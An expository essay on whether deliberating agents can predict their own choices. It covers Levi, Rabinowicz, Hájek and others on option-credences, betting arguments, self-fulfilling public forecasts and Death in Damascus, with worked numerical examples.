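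Determinism returns as a hypothesis the agent may hold about itself, "I run on computer C". The agent cannot refute this hypothesis by simulating C and doing the opposite, because learning what C does at step 1,000 requires simulating 1,000 steps, and by then step 1,000 is over. A faster computer outside could try to tell the agent the answer in advance, but its message would be part of C's input, so it would have to settle on the message before it could work out C's response. Neither attempt produces a contradiction. Taylor concludes that if free choice and determinism are compatible, it is because of the limits on what an agent can know in time.

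This account avoids the complaint about undeclared assumptions because it openly takes ability as basic. It also fits scientific practice, in which calling a theory testable implies that someone is able to test it. But it doesn't explain how to build a deterministic machine that has alternatives, which is what McCarthy wanted to explain. It also has trouble with causes that no agent was around to test. Lightning set fire to forests before there were any agents, and to say so in Taylor's terms one must imagine somebody who could have stopped the lightning. Like the planner, the account assumes a finite list of actions from the start and doesn't explain where the list comes from.

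### Where the list comes from

To predict what Ana will do, we need to know which acts she is comparing, even if we already know all her beliefs and desires. Nobody gave Ana her list of acts, as a programmer did for the phone. Some biologists instead start by asking how organisms come to have their possibilities.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen described organisms as *anticipatory systems*. Such a system contains a model of itself or its surroundings that runs faster than the events it represents, and it adjusts its present behavior to the model's predictions. The present state of the model causes the adjustment, so no influence travels backward from the future. A heating controller anticipates in this sense if it starts the heating in the afternoon because its weather model predicts frost at night, whereas an ordinary thermostat turns on the heating only after the room is cold. Ana's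 phone also anticipates when it rejects the drive because it predicts a 45-minute journey, which then never takes place.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, build on Rosen but ask for more than a predictive model. They distinguish four conditions that writers on agency often run together:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and repairs the structures that keep it going, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | A flame |
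| Goal-directedness | Favors states in which it can continue to exist | A machine whose goal a designer chose |
| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with the environment through an anticipation that it produces and maintains itself | A thermostat, whose sensor and target come from outside |
| Open-endedness | Rebuilds the variables, sensors, acts and norms that define its possibilities | A system that only adjusts parameters in a fixed space |

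López-Díaz and Gershenson do not treat these as stages that every system must pass through in order. For instance, chemists have made polymer vesicles that grow and reproduce, which they classify as self-organizing matter that reproduces without anticipating. They would not count Ana's phone as an agent either, because other people specified its states, actions and goal. McCarthy credits a program like the phone's with a simple kind of free will. These views are compatible because McCarthy is interested in how a system picks from a list of options, while López-Díaz and Gershenson are interested in whether the system made the list.

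They disagree with the planning tradition about open-endedness. In their view, a planner moves within a space that somebody has defined for it, while living things change the space by acquiring new sensors, new ways of acting and new standards of success. An animal lineage that evolves an eye, for example, can respond to differences that did not affect its ancestors' behavior.

A defender of planners can answer that a fixed set of acts doesn't really limit what they can plan. McCarthy and Hayes combine actions as a programmer combines instructions. A monkey that can move a box, climb and reach has a plan for getting bananas that isn't on the list of single acts. Four motor commands allow more than a million sequences of ten (4¹⁰), and if plans can include conditions and loops, they have no maximum length. On this view, when Ana thinks of driving to a station further down the line, she gains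 an option just by recombining acts she already had.

Learning to ride a unicycle is a harder case, and the two sides can easily mean different things by "primitive act." If primitive acts are nerve signals, Ana could ride all along and training only helped her find the sequence, but if they are things she can decide to do and carry out, training added one. How much of an individual's behavior counts as new depends on how finely acts are described, from hardly any at the finest level to every skill at the coarsest. The dispute is therefore empirical only if both sides agree on a level of description before they see the results. Otherwise the defender of a fixed stock of acts can always add the new one to the list afterward.

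López-Díaz and Gershenson propose criteria that suit such a test. An experimenter records which of an organism's sensings guide which of its acts, then looks for new links. A new link counts as a rebuilt possibility only if it was absent from the earlier repertoire, reappears in matched trials, depends on changes the organism itself maintains, and extends or reorganizes what the organism can do while staying viable. If the organism only changes the strength of old links or the order in which it uses them, the fixed-stock view explains the change well enough. The viability condition matters because a damaged organism also behaves in new ways.

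They suggest measuring anticipation with two numbers. The first is how much better an observer can predict the organism's future viability when she knows its internal states as well as its surroundings and reactions. The second is how much its forward-looking behavior deteriorates when she disrupts those internal states, compared with controls that suffer equal general damage. Both are needed because a state that merely accompanies the behavior might score well on the first, and ordinary feedback might score well on the second. They name the slime mold *Physarum*, a single cell without a nervous system, as a candidate. An experimenter could disturb its calcium oscillations while leaving the chemical gradients around it intact, and see whether it loses its adaptive movements in particular.

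López-Díaz and Gershenson call these measures preliminary and report no results that decide between a fixed and a rebuilt space. One could test this directly by fitting a fixed-repertoire model to the first part of an animal's life and checking whether recombining that repertoire produces what the animal does later. If the model failed to produce one odd movement, that would be weak evidence against it, because the record of links may have been incomplete. The case for rebuilding would be much stronger if the model kept failing on acts that the animal performs reliably, and if those acts disappeared when the experimenter blocked the bodily change that preceded them.

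## Whether a chooser can assign probabilities to her own options

Ana may already have a good idea which act on her list she will perform. If she agrees with her colleague's forecast of a 0.9 probability that she will take the train, and she is still choosing, her 0.9 is an *option-credence*, the probability an agent assigns to performing an option before she has decided. Several philosophers hold that she can't have such a credence, or that it would be irrational or useless, because "deliberation crowds out prediction".

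### A weak thesis and a strong one

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions of this view. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. Ana's probability of 0.9 conflicts only with the strong thesis.

The weak thesis has many supporters, including Carl Ginet, Isaac Levi and the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. The main defenders of the strong thesis are Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) also attributes versions of it to the economist Itzhak Gilboa and to Huw Price, and argues against all of them. Rabinowicz and the philosopher James Joyce agree with Hájek.

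In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues that Rabinowicz's weak thesis is still too strong. Ana is certain that she will either take the train or drive, and this certainty doesn't interfere with her deliberation. A probability of 0 also doesn't always rule something out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads never settles at one half is 0, but this is still possible. Levi therefore requires only that each option be a *serious possibility*, meaning that it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes.

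### Betting on one's own act

Theorists often measure a credence by the bets a person would accept. Suppose a bet costs 90 cents and pays 2 euros if it rains. If Ana is equally willing to buy or sell this bet, her *betting rate* for rain, and therefore her credence, is 0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.45. The rate should stay the same if the price and the payout both double.

Spohn argued in 1977 that using bets to measure an agent's probabilities fails for her own acts. Suppose taking the train is worth 10 to Ana and driving is worth 8, and she is offered a bet on driving that costs 1 and pays 5 in the same units. If she buys the bet and drives, she gets 8 − 1 + 5 = 12, which is more than the 10 she would get by refusing it and taking the train. If the cost and payout are both cut to a quarter, buying the bet and driving gives her only 8 − 0.25 + 1.25 = 9, so she does better to refuse it and take the train.

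| Price | Payout | Price ÷ payout | Bet and drive | Refuse and take the train | Ana's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 12 | 10 | Bet and drive |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 9 | 10 | Refuse and take the train |
| 95 | 99 | 0.96 | 12 | 10 | Bet and drive |

Ana accepts a bet if its net gain exceeds 2 and refuses it otherwise, because she needs a gain that large to prefer driving to taking the train. So she refuses the second bet, although its ratio of price to payout is the same as the first's, and accepts the third, although its ratio is far worse. If these were bets on rain, she would accept them up to some ratio and refuse them above it. Her bets therefore don't determine a probability that she will drive.

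But the table leaves out the danger that Ana buys the bet and then walks to the station from habit. If she thinks she might do this, the price of the bet matters again. With the third bet, walking would leave her with 10 − 95 = −85. If she gives walking a probability of q, buying that bet is worth 12 − 97q, which is more than 10 only if q is below about 2%. The first bet is worth 12 − 3q, so she can accept it even if q is 60%.

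Rabinowicz makes this objection in general terms. Spohn's argument requires an agent who is certain she will do whatever is best. If she has also worked out what is best, she is certain what she will do, which contradicts the weak thesis. Spohn would then be defending the strong thesis by denying the weak one.

Rabinowicz tries to repair the argument without assuming certainty. Ana thinks she is unlikely to drive, but the offer of a good bet on driving makes it likely that she will. The offer changes the probability it was meant to measure. However, this version applies equally to next Tuesday's journey, since a bet placed today could give her a reason to drive then. That is a problem because Levi sees nothing wrong with credences about one's later choices, and few people would want to give them up.

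One solution is to imagine that Ana forgets each bet as soon as she places it. A bet on next Tuesday's journey then can't influence that journey, so it can measure her credence. Forgetting doesn't help with a bet on the choice she is making now, because she settles the bet and the journey together. She faces a single decision among four combinations: bet or no bet, with the train or the car.

Levi builds his own argument on such combinations. Suppose Ana can buy a bet that pays 4 if she takes the train. At a price of 3.90, betting and taking the train gives her 10.10, which is 0.10 more than taking the train alone. At a price of 4, she breaks even on the bet if she takes the train. So her betting rate for the train is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and if her credence equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will take the train.

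Rabinowicz objects that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do each by itself. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle is willing to swerve out and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate unless he is sure he will swerve. Similarly, Ana's willingness to bet and take the train doesn't show that she would pay 4 for the bet on its own. Levi replies that in his example the combination is itself an option, so Ana is certain that choosing it brings about both parts. The bet would arise on its own if the journey weren't hers to decide, and in that case he allows her a credence about it.

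Levi's reply works for the combined decision, but it also shows that the price measures Ana's preference. She would pay up to 4 because she prefers the train and can take it. A person who had never thought about how likely she was to take the train would pay the same. An opponent can accept this and still hold that Ana has a credence that the bet fails to measure.

Bets can fail to measure credences even about ordinary events. A stranger who offers odds on a horse may know something about it, so the offer itself gives a reason to revise one's credence. Theorists who measure credences by bets avoid this problem by imagining a bookmaker without hidden motives. Few people take the problem to show that nobody has credences about horses.

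Levi accepts much of this. In 2007 he wrote that he had always meant the argument to be conditional on the assumption that credences equal betting rates. An agent who drops the assumption can assign probabilities to her options without incoherence, but he calls such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation.

### Whether option-credences do any work

The evidential rule gives some support to the claim that probabilities for one's own options are useless. In the original voucher scheme, it ranked the journeys using only the probability of a voucher given each journey. If Ana lowers P(train) from 0.9 to 0.2 and keeps those conditional probabilities fixed, the values stay at 9 for the train and 2 for driving.

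However, conditioning on the train requires dividing by P(train), and if the strong thesis is right, Ana has no such probability. Rabinowicz answers that she can have the conditional credence without a credence in the train, provided that her credences could be coherently extended to include one. This form of evidential decision theory is compatible with the strong thesis, but Jeffrey's original version isn't, because it assigns probabilities to acts as well as to everything else.

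Such gaps are hard to maintain. Ana gives a voucher a 90% chance on train days and a 10% chance on driving days. Suppose she also thinks that she took the train on about 98.8% of the mornings with a voucher and 50% of those without. These four numbers are all conditional probabilities, but together they fit only one value of P(train), 0.9. To leave P(train) without a value, she must have no view on at least one of the four.

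The causal rule depends more directly on the missing number, because it uses the unconditional probability of a voucher. If p is Ana's credence that she will take the train, that probability is:

P(voucher) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

In the original scheme p made no difference to the ranking. Now let the voucher be good only at the station café this morning. It is worth 10 euros to Ana if she goes by train and nothing if she drives, while driving is worth 5 euros in any case. The causal value of the train is 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p. This exceeds 5 only if p is above 0.5, so a causal theorist can't advise Ana without knowing how likely she thinks she is to take the train. (Her credence may also shift as she takes the advice in, and some choices never settle down as a result.)

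Levi noticed this dependence and drew the opposite conclusion. In Newcomb's problem, too, probabilities for the predictor's forecasts imply probabilities for the chooser's own acts. Levi rejects probabilities for one's own acts, so he holds that such cases are not proper decision problems and can't show a conflict between causal decision theory and its rivals. He keeps theories that evaluate an act only by the probabilities of its consequences given that act. On such a theory, Ana takes the train to the café without using p, because 0.9 × 10 = 9 is more than 5.

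This position is consistent, but it disqualifies Ana's morning with the vouchers, which looks like an ordinary choice. A causal theorist will think that a principle with this result is mistaken. The evidence on whether option-credences are idle therefore depends on the decision theory, since they have no effect on the evidential ranking of options but can decide the causal ranking.

Ruling out credences about one's own options also rules out some credences about other things. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not have a credence about going to Iraq, he may not have one about her worrying either. Game theorists face the same difficulty. The economist Robert Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium, one kind of solution to games, assumes that all the players share probabilities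 for every combination of acts, including their own. Rabinowicz thinks that game theory can often manage with less, for instance with players who each believe that the *others* are rational, but he admits that he doesn't know whether Aumann's result would still hold.

### Whether certainty removes an option

Levi also supports the strong thesis by combining the betting argument with his weak thesis. If Ana has option-credences that match her betting rates, she is certain that she will take the train, the better act. Driving is then no longer a serious possibility for her, so by the weak thesis it isn't an option. Only the best options remain, so a rule such as "maximize expected value" excludes nothing. Levi calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and he gives up option-credences to keep the rule useful.

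Hájek replies that "available" can mean either that the agent is able to perform an option or that her beliefs do not rule it out. A diner who is certain he will choose the red wine is still able to choose the white, and the rule still correctly ranks the white below the red. McCarthy and Hayes's wire test supports Hájek on this point, because its result does not depend on how sure Ana is that she won't drive.

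Hájek also doubts that rational agents must be certain of their own rationality, since their evidence usually leaves open that they might lapse. Even if Ana were certain that she would choose rationally, she might not know which journey is rational until she deliberates. Levi could answer that an ideally rational agent sees the best option at once. But such an agent doesn't need to deliberate, so she would have no deliberation to crowd out her predictions.

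### Deciding what one already knows one will do

Certainty may still affect deliberation even if it doesn't affect ability. On Kapitan's account of open alternatives, Nadia stopped considering chocolate ice cream because her beliefs implied that she wouldn't choose it. Kapitan uses beliefs rather than knowledge because people can stop deliberating about an option without knowing that they won't take it. A man who believes that he won't fly to Copenhagen tomorrow doesn't deliberate about flying there, but he doesn't know that he will stay at home, because an emergency could still send him.

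On this account, even a specific prophecy may leave every option open. Suppose an astrologer convinces Nadia that the stars have already ruled out one of the 32 remaining flavors, without telling her which. Kapitan thinks she can sensibly go on choosing.

Kapitan derives a further condition, that an agent who treats an act as open presumes that she as yet believes neither that she will do it nor that she won't. The presumption can be mistaken. Mr. Hawkins decides at 10 a.m. to take his son bowling at 3 p.m. and asks his secretary to remind him at 2:45. At 2:44 he has forgotten and is wondering whether to play golf instead. He readily accepts the reminder, which suggests that he intended to go bowling, and believed he would, all along. So a stored belief about one's own act doesn't prevent deliberation. Only a belief the agent has in mind could do that. A credence of 0.9 isn't such a belief,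 so Kapitan's condition supports at most a version of the weak thesis.

Others have argued that any belief about one's own act interferes with deciding on it. Richard Taylor argued that a person can know what she will do only by inferring it or by deciding it, and that in either case she cannot deliberate about it. Hunt (1997), in *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, answers that people can also come to believe things about their future acts from fortune-tellers, hypnosis or a blow on the head. Ginet thought that deciding is a way of coming to know what one will do, so nobody can decide to do what she already knows she will do. Hunt thinks this confuses belief with intention. If a fortune-teller convinces Ana that she will drive tomorrow, she believes that she will drive but hasn't yet formed an intention to do so.

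Hunt considers Kapitan's argument the strongest of those he examines. It has two steps:

1. If Ana believes that she will drive, she regards the matter as closed.
2. If she regards the matter as closed, she has no reason to form an intention about it.

Hunt grants the second step, with minor exceptions. An intention to do what will happen anyway is superfluous, and an intention to do the impossible has no effect. But he questions the first step. Kapitan requires driving to be open relative to *all* the beliefs Ana has in view, including "I will drive". Hunt asks why any beliefs should matter except those about what causes her to drive.

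Whether a belief about what one will do makes deliberation pointless depends on the source of the belief. Suppose Ana knows that she will take the train because she knows that she will compare the two journeys and find the train better. She can't conclude that the comparison is unnecessary, because her prediction depends on it, as the chess program's next move depended on its calculation. If she expected to be on the train because someone would carry her aboard, she would have no reason to compare anything. Kapitan's condition applies equally to both beliefs. It fits how people usually behave, since someone who is sure of the result seldom deliberates, but it doesn't show that deliberating would be inconsistent.

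### Evidence about oneself

Price argues that from the agent's own point of view there is no evidence about how she will choose. He takes the idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote that his present action was "the only ultimate contingency". Elsewhere Price claims that the agent's authority over her own acts overrides any prediction of them. Hájek replies that Ana has the same record of past mornings as her colleague, and perhaps also a slight inclination towards the train that nobody else can detect. Her authority would then give her better grounds for a credence than her colleague has. Joyce goes further and treats the agent's own volition as evidence of what she will do, an idea related to what the philosopher David Velleman calls epistemic freedom.

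Jennie Louise describes a different worry, that deliberating presupposes that I am an agent who can act on reasons, whereas predicting my act seems to treat me as an object moved by causes. Hájek answers that onlookers predict people's choices all the time without denying that those people are agents. They often do it by imagining what reasons the person has.

These answers are convincing for a choice of wine or a journey to work. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, argues that Hájek chose easy cases and so missed why anyone finds the thesis attractive. She takes a harder case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, which requires months of training, and she has kept about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. Believing that she will keep this one would go against her evidence, but if she believes that she will probably give up, it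 is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. Vavova finds the same puzzle in marriage vows, in giving up smoking, and among women who plan a career in philosophy and know how many have left it.

She compares this with a runner who trains reliably but can enter the race only by winning a lottery, with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both women, but the first woman can decide whether to keep training, while the second has no control over the lottery. If the first woman treats her 30% chance as if it were also outside her control, she makes a factual mistake about what she controls and may cause her own failure.

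In Vavova's view, deliberation "complicates" prediction but doesn't abolish it, and she doesn't conclude that the first woman has no credence. The statistics are still relevant to how one goes about a difficult act. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try at a stressful time and without support, and so make failure more likely. Vavova suggests two ways deliberation might complicate prediction. The runner's credence in success might differ from the statistical chance because the outcome is up to her, or she might keep the same estimate but hold it less firmly than the lottery runner holds hers.

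The first suggestion is risky because if the runner raises her credence to 50% and bets accordingly on a long series of such resolutions, she will lose money unless she starts keeping half of them. The second suggestion avoids that problem, but the difference between the two women may not require a special kind of credence. The runner can ask how likely she is to succeed if she joins a training group, and the answer may be 60%. The woman in the lottery can do nothing comparable to improve her chance. Both can start from 30%, and the runner can treat that number as a reason to plan.

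### Credences in suspense

Last night Ana gave a probability of 0.9 to taking the train. The strong thesis implies that she loses this probability when she begins to deliberate at breakfast and gains a new one once she has decided. Rabinowicz and Hájek both object that she has learned nothing at breakfast that could justify the loss. Rabinowicz sketches a milder reading, on which the part of the mind that estimates probabilities keeps the 0.9, but the part that makes choices can't use it.

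Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, argue that such gaps in credence are common and harmless. Their title plays on Hájek's name for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". In their example, a detective named Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. An airport arrivals board is in a similar state while its flaps are turning. If deliberation is a way of updating one's view of what one will do, it too will produce a gap until it is finished.

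Liu and Price recognize that the comparison is imperfect, because Marple has new evidence and Ana may have none. They try to explain what is special about deliberation by the "transparency" of a person's access to some of her own present states of mind. We usually answer a question about our own attitude by considering its subject. Asked whether she believes it will rain, Ana looks at the clouds rather than searching her mind for a belief. Asked at breakfast whether she intends to take the train, she considers whether to take it. Her colleague can treat her intention as a fact to discover, but she answers the question of what she will do by considering what to do. This would explain how she can lack something that he has, even though she is closer to the evidence.

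Liu and Price don't deny that Ana can keep last night's 0.9 in memory, marked as out of date. They regard whether to call that a credence as a question of terminology, and they think much of the dispute is terminological too. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* extends this diagnosis to Joyce, who counts an agent's intentions as a special kind of belief. On this reading, Joyce agrees with Ramsey that a deliberating agent has no credences, in Ramsey's sense, about her acts, and he disagrees with Levi mainly about what should be called a credence.

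Terminology doesn't settle everything, because Ana's choice in the café example depends on whether she may use 0.9 for P(train). In a 2015 talk, Price proposed that a deliberator may have credences about her options, but "muted" ones that don't guide her decision, as if she had pressed a clutch. Hájek asks what remains of a credence once it has lost its usual function. The café example suggests that the credence need lose only one of its uses. Ana shouldn't treat the fact that she will probably take the train as a reason to take it, but she may use the same 0.9 to estimate whether a voucher is waiting.

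### Which versions survive

The strong thesis is wrong if it rules out all credences an agent might have about her own options, and Levi doesn't defend it in that form. A narrower claim about measurement is correct. When an agent can decide on a bet and the act it concerns together, the price she would pay for the bet doesn't show how likely she thinks the act is. Credences about her options are useless for ranking acts evidentially, but they are useful in causal decision theory and in planning a difficult resolution.

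The weak thesis is more plausible as an account of what people have in mind while they deliberate than as a limit on what they can do. Someone who is aware that she is certain what she will do will usually stop comparing her options, though she may still be able to act otherwise and her certainty may rest on that comparison. A forecast short of certainty doesn't stop her from comparing them. Ana can agree with her colleague about the 0.9 probability, buy a monthly rail pass because of it, and still ask herself at breakfast whether to drive that day.

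## When a prediction of a choice affects the choice

Ana's colleague could also tell her his forecast. If he says at breakfast that she will take the train, she may drive just to prove him wrong, even though she would have taken the train if he hadn't told her.

### A device that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, simplifies this situation to a box with a green light and a red light. Anyone may give the box a prediction of which light it will flash next, and the box then flashes the other one. Such a *counterpredictive device* is easy to build in a deterministic world, since a short computer program can output 0 when its input is 1 and 1 when its input is 0.

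The device raises a puzzle about determinism. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the forces of nature and the position of everything, and could therefore calculate the whole future. If such an intelligence existed inside the world and had to feed its prediction to the box, determinism would seem to guarantee that the prediction was correct, but the box would flash whichever color the intelligence had not predicted.

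Ismael concludes that nobody can reveal a correct prediction to the box. The prediction is part of the box's input, like the outside computer's message in Jessica Taylor's account, and revealing either answer makes it false. More information, time or computing power doesn't help. Speed matters only in a different version of the puzzle, from Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), in which the contrary agent never hears the prediction and has to reproduce the predictor's calculation before acting.

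A prediction can still be correct if nobody enters it into the box. A bystander who sees somebody enter "green" can write "red" on a slip of paper and be sure it is correct. The person who enters "green" can also privately expect red, but then she doesn't believe her own entry.

Ismael reconciles this with determinism by pointing out that only the total state of the world fixes the future. No list of past events is enough to fix a later one, because something not on the list could always interfere. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so an event a minute from now can depend on signals that nobody here can have received yet. A predictor inside the world therefore can't collect everything it needs in time to announce the result.

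This argument rules out Laplace's intelligence, but it is hardly needed to explain why predictions about the box fail. The flash depends on little besides the input, so an engineer who knows the wiring has nearly all the relevant information. The engineer still can't announce the right color, because the announcement affects the flash.

### Whether deliberation limits prediction

The philosopher Amanda Askell draws a more general conclusion from a human case in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). A machine predicts people's next acts with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob is a rebel who, when told the probability that he will do something, does it if the figure is below 50% and doesn't otherwise. Researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do once he has seen its answer.

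Three assumptions conflict here:

- Some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- Bob's process always defies the prediction it receives.
- Somebody can connect the two.

Giving up the last assumption would mean that the machine broke down whenever anyone tried the experiment, with no independent reason why it should. Giving up the second would mean that Bob couldn't defy a forecast he had just read. Askell is most willing to give up the first. On her view, it isn't always possible to predict what an agent who is free to choose will do, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random. Unlike Levi's thesis, this view lets agents predict many of their own acts, but it also limits what other people can predict.

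The example supports only the claim that Bob can't be shown a correct prediction, which is narrower than that wording suggests. His act is still predictable, because a second machine that read the first machine's output could predict it perfectly. Askell accepts that the difficulty arises where predictions affect what they predict, but she doesn't find it very worrying.

Bob could also try to defy his own forecasts. Askell allows that he may fail, because he might be unable to avoid an accurate forecast between forming an intention and acting on it. Bob enjoys proving forecasts wrong, so he has a reason to consult them. This makes his case an exception to the rule, which Joyce defends, that the probability of an act is no reason for or against it.

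### Forecasts that come true after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the activity it predicted. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied by separating private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. They showed that a public prediction can come true even when people react to it, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts that year.

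Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast x of the share of voters who will turn out. Of every 100 voters, 30 always vote and 30 never do. The other 40 see less need for their own vote when many others are going, so each of them stays at home if the forecast exceeds a personal limit. If these limits lie evenly between 0 and 1, the turnout is:

0.3 + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.7 − 0.4x

The forecast x comes true if x = 0.7 − 0.4x, which gives x = 0.5. If a newspaper published 0.7, turnout would be 0.42. If it then published each turnout as its forecast for the next election, the next two turnouts would be 0.532 and 0.487. Each error is 0.4 times the size of the previous one, so the forecasts approach 0.5. If turnout fell by more than one point for each point added to the forecast, the errors would grow instead. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a similar process in machine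 learning, where engineers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its own predictions have changed. Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, given some conditions on how the engineers score errors.

The general result uses a *response function* R, which gives the outcome R(x) that follows forecast x. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and R is continuous, then R(x) = x for at least one x. Continuity means that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Any unbroken curve that runs from the left edge to the right edge and stays inside the square must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

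Bob is certain to lift the pencil if the forecast probability that he will lift it is below 0.5, and certain not to otherwise, so no forecast matches the probability that results from it. Ismael's box accepts only two predictions, so there is no intermediate prediction that could match the response.

Continuity is sufficient for a correct public forecast but not necessary. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. The 40 undecided voters are hermits, while depositors in a bank run are trackers. Suppose that all depositors withdraw their money if the forecast is that at least half of them will:

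| Who reacts | Outcome after forecast x | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 0.7 − 0.4x | 0.5 |
| Bob | 1 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |
| Depositors | 0 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 1 | 0 and 1 |

Each of the 40 voters also switches abruptly, but they switch at different forecasts, and in a large electorate the switches add up to an almost smooth line. A crowd can therefore be easier to forecast publicly than one person, if its members differ enough. If all 40 stayed at home whenever the forecast exceeded 0.5, turnout would be 0.7 after a forecast of 0.5 or less and 0.3 after a higher one, and no forecast would come true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's objection that the 1954 results rarely apply because social reactions are rarely continuous.

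Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, this requires knowing how many people will believe the forecast. If half of the 40 voters ignored the newspaper and voted anyway, turnout would be 0.7 − 0.2x. The correct forecast would then be 0.583, and publishing 0.5 would produce a turnout of 0.6. In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each error, and the forecaster does not need to know how many will believe the forecast if there are enough hermits among them. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had found that in markets under uncertainty, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically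 correct prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster can partly get around Bob's jump by randomizing. Suppose she tosses a coin each time to decide whether to tell him 0.49 or 0.51. He acts after hearing 0.49 and refrains after hearing 0.51, so he acts half the time, which matches her average forecast of 0.5. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that algorithms can learn randomized forecasts that pass many such tests of calibration, however the outcome depends on the forecast. These tests can be quite demanding, but no forecaster could pass a test that scored forecasts below 0.5 separately from the rest, because Bob always acts after the lower forecasts and never after the others.

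Calibrated forecasts can also be of little use. Suppose each pupil's chance of passing an exam equals whatever chance the teacher announces. If she announces 0.5 for everyone, about half of them pass and her forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell who will pass. If she announces 1 for everyone, they all pass and her forecasts are again calibrated. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, because calibration doesn't account for the forecaster's power to change those outcomes.

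### An agent who hears her own prediction

If Levi is wrong and an agent may have option-credences, she is in a similar position when she consults them. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper made one such case famous in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, because Death works from an appointment book based on reliable predictions, and it listed Aleppo.

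Now let a woman face the same choice, certain that Death's prediction of where she will go is correct. Surviving is worth 1 to her, dying is worth 0, and the journey to Aleppo costs 0.2. If p is her credence that she will go to Aleppo, p is also her credence that Death will be waiting there. The causal values are:

- Aleppo: (1 − p) − 0.2 = 0.8 − p
- Damascus: p

If p is 0.1, Aleppo is worth 0.7 and Damascus 0.1, so she has reason to leave. But once she has nearly decided to leave, p is 0.9, and Aleppo is worth −0.1 and Damascus 0.9. Deciding to stay would reverse the ranking again. The two values are equal only at p = 0.4.

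The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled how such a deliberation might proceed. The agent calculates the values of her options, adjusts her credences about what she will do, updates her other beliefs to match, and calculates again. She raises her credence in an option only if its value exceeds the average value of her options, weighted by her current credences. Skyrms says that deliberation of this kind "seeks the good".

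Suppose she changes p at each step by a quarter of the difference between the values of Aleppo and Damascus. Starting from 0.1, p goes to 0.25, 0.325 and 0.363, and approaches 0.4. If she changes p by the whole difference, it alternates between 0.1 and 0.7 forever. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that deliberation in separate steps can oscillate like this, and that it settles if the adjustments shrink suitably over time.

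In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proves that an equilibrium exists whenever the agent has finitely many options and her updating is continuous. He uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as Grunberg and Modigliani did for public forecasts. His proof has to exclude predictors whose behavior depends discontinuously on the agent's credences, but he thinks physics rules them out anyway, because its laws are probably continuous. By the same reasoning, a physical Bob's switch at 0.5 could not be perfectly sharp. His response would pass through every intermediate value over some tiny range of forecasts, and an observer could learn almost nothing about what he would do from a forecast in that range.

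A problem can have several equilibria. In the café example, the train was worth 1 + 8p and driving was worth 5. If Ana starts at p = 0.9, the train is worth 8.2, so she becomes more confident that she will take it until p reaches 1. If she starts at p = 0.3, the train is worth 3.4, and she ends up certain that she will drive. Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational person is in an equilibrium with the highest utility, which for Ana is being certain that she will take the train, worth 9.

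### What to do at the equilibrium

At p = 0.4, both cities have a value of 0.4, so the woman's calculation favors neither, but she still has to go to one of them. She could toss a coin, which would give her an even chance of escape if there were no fare and Death couldn't foresee how the coin would land. But Arntzenius points out that people rarely have a suitable chance device, and that having one would change the decision problem. The philosopher Paul Weirich stipulates that Death would learn of any randomizing and come to wherever she is.

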